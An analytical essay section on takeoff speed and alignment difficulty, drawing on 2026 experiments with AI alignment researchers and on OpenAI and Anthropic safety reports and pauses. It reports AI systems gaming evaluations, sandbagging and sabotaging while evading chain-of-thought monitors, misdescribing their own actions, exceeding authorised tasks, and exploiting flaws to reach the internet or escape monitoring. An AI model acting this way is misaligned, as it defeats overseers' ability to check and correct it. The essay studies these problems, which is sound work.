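Describing a fast takeoff might put people in a gloomier mood. To test for this, researchers could also ask about something that takeoff speed can't affect, such as the chance of a severe pandemic before takeoff begins. If people thought a pandemic more likely in the fast scenario, their answers about alignment would be suspect. Researchers could also check whether the same people are gloomy across fields, as Heninger suggested. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Forecasting Research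 Institute's 2022 tournament, which already has forecasts of nuclear, biological and AI risks from the same people.

Another check is to ask people to assume a particular theory of intelligence. Someone who reasons as in the two-theory example should stop linking speed and difficulty once they assume one of the theories. Anyone who still links them must have another reason or be answering based on mood.

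None of this would show whether respondents had worked out their theory themselves or borrowed it. Researchers could test the influence of a source by giving randomly chosen respondents an essay arguing for one core insight. If the essay raised their estimates of both fast takeoff and hard alignment, a shared source could produce the correlation. In a similar experiment, Field randomly assigned people one of four passages about AI, but their views changed only slightly, so a single short reading may not be enough.

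## Evidence from experiments and from AI companies

Surveys only show what people believe, but by the end of 2026 there was also some direct evidence. Researchers had tried giving alignment work to AI systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported how their newest models behaved and what the companies did when the results were bad. None of this evidence comes from a takeoff, but it bears on two questions that the arguments so far had to answer by assumption: whether alignment research speeds up when capabilities research does, and whether trouble with alignment changes how fast companies go.

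### Ten known problems for AI researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic asked how alignment can keep up now that AI models help to build their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published that August by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives a partial answer. In its experiment, AI did better than the ideas of 28 experienced people.

Chen and colleagues chose ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, they picked a small, openly available language model and had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix the misbehaviour.

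Each of the five copies read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Claude also checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or learned from a stronger model. The small model then trained for about half an hour on a single chip. The copies could read each other's results and kept proposing and testing methods for up to 48 hours.

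Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 90% counted as 75%. They combined the scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to help on every benchmark to score above zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

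The copies found methods that worked for all ten failures. The top methods improved scores on benchmarks the copies had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly worked in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that AI closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

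Those figures overstate the AI team's advantage over people. The 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, whereas the AI team tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of the AI team's advantage is therefore luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement was typically off by three percentage points, the best-looking one would appear about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

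The experimenters conclude that AI can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match. The AI cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no clear difference, so a shortage of good human ideas may not be much of an obstacle for problems like these.

The experiment shows that AI can speed up one kind of alignment research. It has no equivalent for capabilities research, so it doesn't show whether the same copies of Claude would have sped that up more.

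### Why these may be the easy ones

The ten failures all had public benchmarks, so somebody had already worked out what to look for and how to score it. Lifland's argument that capabilities research and alignment research share their returns is most plausible for failures like these, because an AI that is good at finding ways to raise a mathematics score will probably be good at finding ways to lower a deception score.

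The formal paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more cautious title than the blog post. It also lists reasons why other failures could be harder to mitigate. Some are new or rare, so nobody has a benchmark for them. Others may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Forty-eight hours is enough for 96 consecutive half-hour training runs, but not for one three-day trial. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

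Suppose alignment research would take people 100 months, 80 on problems that have a usable score and 20 on problems that don't. If AI does the first kind ten times faster and can't help with the second, the total falls to 28 months, which is only 3.6 times faster. If AI does the first kind a hundred times faster, the total is still almost 21 months. Capabilities research would get closer to the full speed-up if nearly all of it has a usable score. This weakens the earlier conclusion that alignment can keep pace in a fast takeoff because AIs can do the research quickly, since it can keep pace only on the problems they know how to measure.

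Chen and colleagues also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method for another chance at a high score. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts. But Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and say that an AI researcher more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluations.

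One part of the study is closer to what would happen in a takeoff. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the early version to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is progress from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which a method found by an earlier team of AI agents showed no significant benefit on a production model.

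It also resembles one step in a process where each AI aligns a slightly more capable successor. But the capability gap was small, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment. The audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

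### Whether better models behave better

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Such scores can give the impression that models become better aligned simply by becoming more capable, in which case fast progress would itself solve the alignment problem. The correlation also means that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

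The correlation may be due more to the benchmarks than to alignment. For example, a model that knows more facts will give fewer false answers on a test of honesty, even if it is no more honest. A forecaster who sees capability and safety scores rising together therefore can't conclude that alignment is keeping up. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they compared each small model with itself before and after a short period of training, and didn't let it learn from a stronger one.

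More capability can also come with worse behaviour. A study that Anthropic summarises on its Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. In Greenblatt's estimate, more than 100,000 copies of an AI work in parallel. If this result holds for large research teams, tests on single models could make such a workforce look safer than it is.

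The evidence from OpenAI's 2026 models is mixed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's most capable broadly deployed model and was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Outsiders were less sure. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Greenblatt, who helped investigate one of the summer's security incidents. He wasn't encouraged to see several specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero, because it suggested that OpenAI had suppressed those behaviours without changing the drives behind them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks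 in a simulation. Greater capability could confound this comparison too, since a stronger model may complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete.

Astra was also harder to monitor. Like other recent models, it writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought before it acts, and OpenAI uses other AI systems to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

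*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests. Its author thinks that in a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote on X that he was deeply worried by the trend, and The Stack, a technology news site, quotes him as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

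This makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitors catch 80 cases in the older model but only 40 in the newer one. The newer model gets half as many flags although it misbehaves just as often. The actual fall in monitorability may have been much smaller than in this example, and Astra also did better in tests of its actions, such as whether it made unauthorised transactions. But a company still needs to know how well its monitors work before it can treat fewer flags as evidence of better alignment.

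The opposite happened with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misdescribed what it had done, and could go beyond the task that users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing them.

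Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Developers want a model to push through obstacles, but lacking permission can be one of those obstacles. If that is why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse, the same persistence made it more useful and harder to control. An AI that runs long research projects on its own would need a lot of persistence, so persistence could connect fast takeoff with hard alignment even if capability never jumps. This is only a possible explanation, and OpenAI said it would investigate what went wrong.

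OpenAI's alignment test results improved from Sol to Astra, then got worse from Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, although capability rose both times. Two changes in opposite directions don't establish a trend, but they count against assuming that misbehaviour will keep falling at a steady rate, as it did in the tests that EleutherAI used for its model. OpenAI designed most of its alignment tests itself, ran them on its own models and chose what to publish.

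### What the companies slowed down

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused because its agents had been involved in a security incident and early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

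Some of the costs would continue after the pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed budget, that leaves about 17% less computing power for the work itself.

The pause also changed how OpenAI divided its effort. Many research projects had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment projects. A pause like this gives alignment more time and a larger share of the work done during the pause. By the earlier arithmetic, the change in share can matter more than the added time.

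A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found. The two pauses add up to about 25 days in three months, although some work continued during the first. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

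Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model without an incident of this kind. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

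Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. If a company trained a new generation of models every four months, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, but it could double the cycle if AI had cut it to two weeks. In either case, the company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

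These decisions would affect takeoff speed by different amounts. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but takeoff depends more on how AI is used inside the company, where a model can speed up research even if it is never released. Delaying training or restricting the use of new models in research affects takeoff more directly.

All of this happened during fairly ordinary development. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reported no sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI. A company that accepts a six-week delay under those conditions might behave differently if AI were making its research ten times faster, because six weeks would then lose it more than a year of progress at the old pace.

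### When trouble with alignment slows takeoff

The pauses suggest another reason slow takeoff and hard alignment would occur together. In Lifland's argument, unproductive research causes both. Here, hard alignment slows takeoff because developers notice their models misbehaving and pause to fix the problem. If alignment is easy, they don't have this reason to pause.

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is 50% likely to be hard. Serious trouble shows up in tests 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% if it is not. Takeoff is 70% likely to be slow if trouble shows up and 40% likely otherwise. Learning that takeoff is slow then raises the chance of hard alignment from 50% to 58%, and learning that it is fast lowers the chance to 40%. The first row of the table shows this case. The second row changes only the chance of a slow takeoff if trouble shows up, and the third changes how often trouble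 shows up. All the figures are made up.

| Case | Chance that trouble shows up if alignment is hard | Same, if it is easier | Chance of slow takeoff if trouble shows up | Chance of hard alignment if takeoff is slow | Same, if takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers see trouble and slow down | 80% | 20% | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| Competition limits the slowdown | 80% | 20% | 50% | 53% | 47% |
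| Hard alignment mostly stays hidden | 20% | 50% | 70% | 46% | 55% |

The correlation is useful mainly to people who can't see the test results. In the first case, problems in the tests raise the chance that alignment is hard to 80%, and that chance stays the same whether or not the company then slows down. Anyone who has read about GPT-6.1 Astra's deception learns nothing more about alignment from its delay.

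Alignment problems also only partly explain the 2026 slowdowns. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the mechanism best, because test results led directly to it. OpenAI's two training pauses had as much to do with weak security around its models as with how the models behaved. Anthropic described its delay as a precaution. Delays for reasons like these, like a pause forced by a power shortage, are weaker evidence of how hard alignment is.

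Competition could weaken the correlation further, as in the second row. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half the lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta when OpenAI announced its August pause. If one company stops and its rivals don't, takeoff may come only slightly later, and the company that reaches it first may be the one that reacted least to signs of trouble.

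In the essay announcing the delay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping for that reason would be an extreme version of the first row, although it would take very clear evidence, and other companies might continue.

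The more serious objection is that developers may not notice the worst problems. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between developers who know they have failed to find a way to align the next model and developers who wrongly believe they have succeeded. Only the first group has a reason to stop. Mistaken confidence might be more likely if alignment is hard, because an AI that hides its aims is harder to align than one that misbehaves openly, and it also gives developers fewer warning signs.

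That is the third row, where the correlation reverses and a fast takeoff becomes a sign of hard alignment. This case is more plausible given OpenAI's finding that Astra can evade some of its monitors when pushed, and given a review by METR and Redwood Research, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

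Whether an uneventful period is good news therefore depends on how well developers can detect trouble. If no trouble shows up, the chance that alignment is hard falls from 50% to 20% in the first case but rises to 62% in the third, where the developers would have no reason to slow down.
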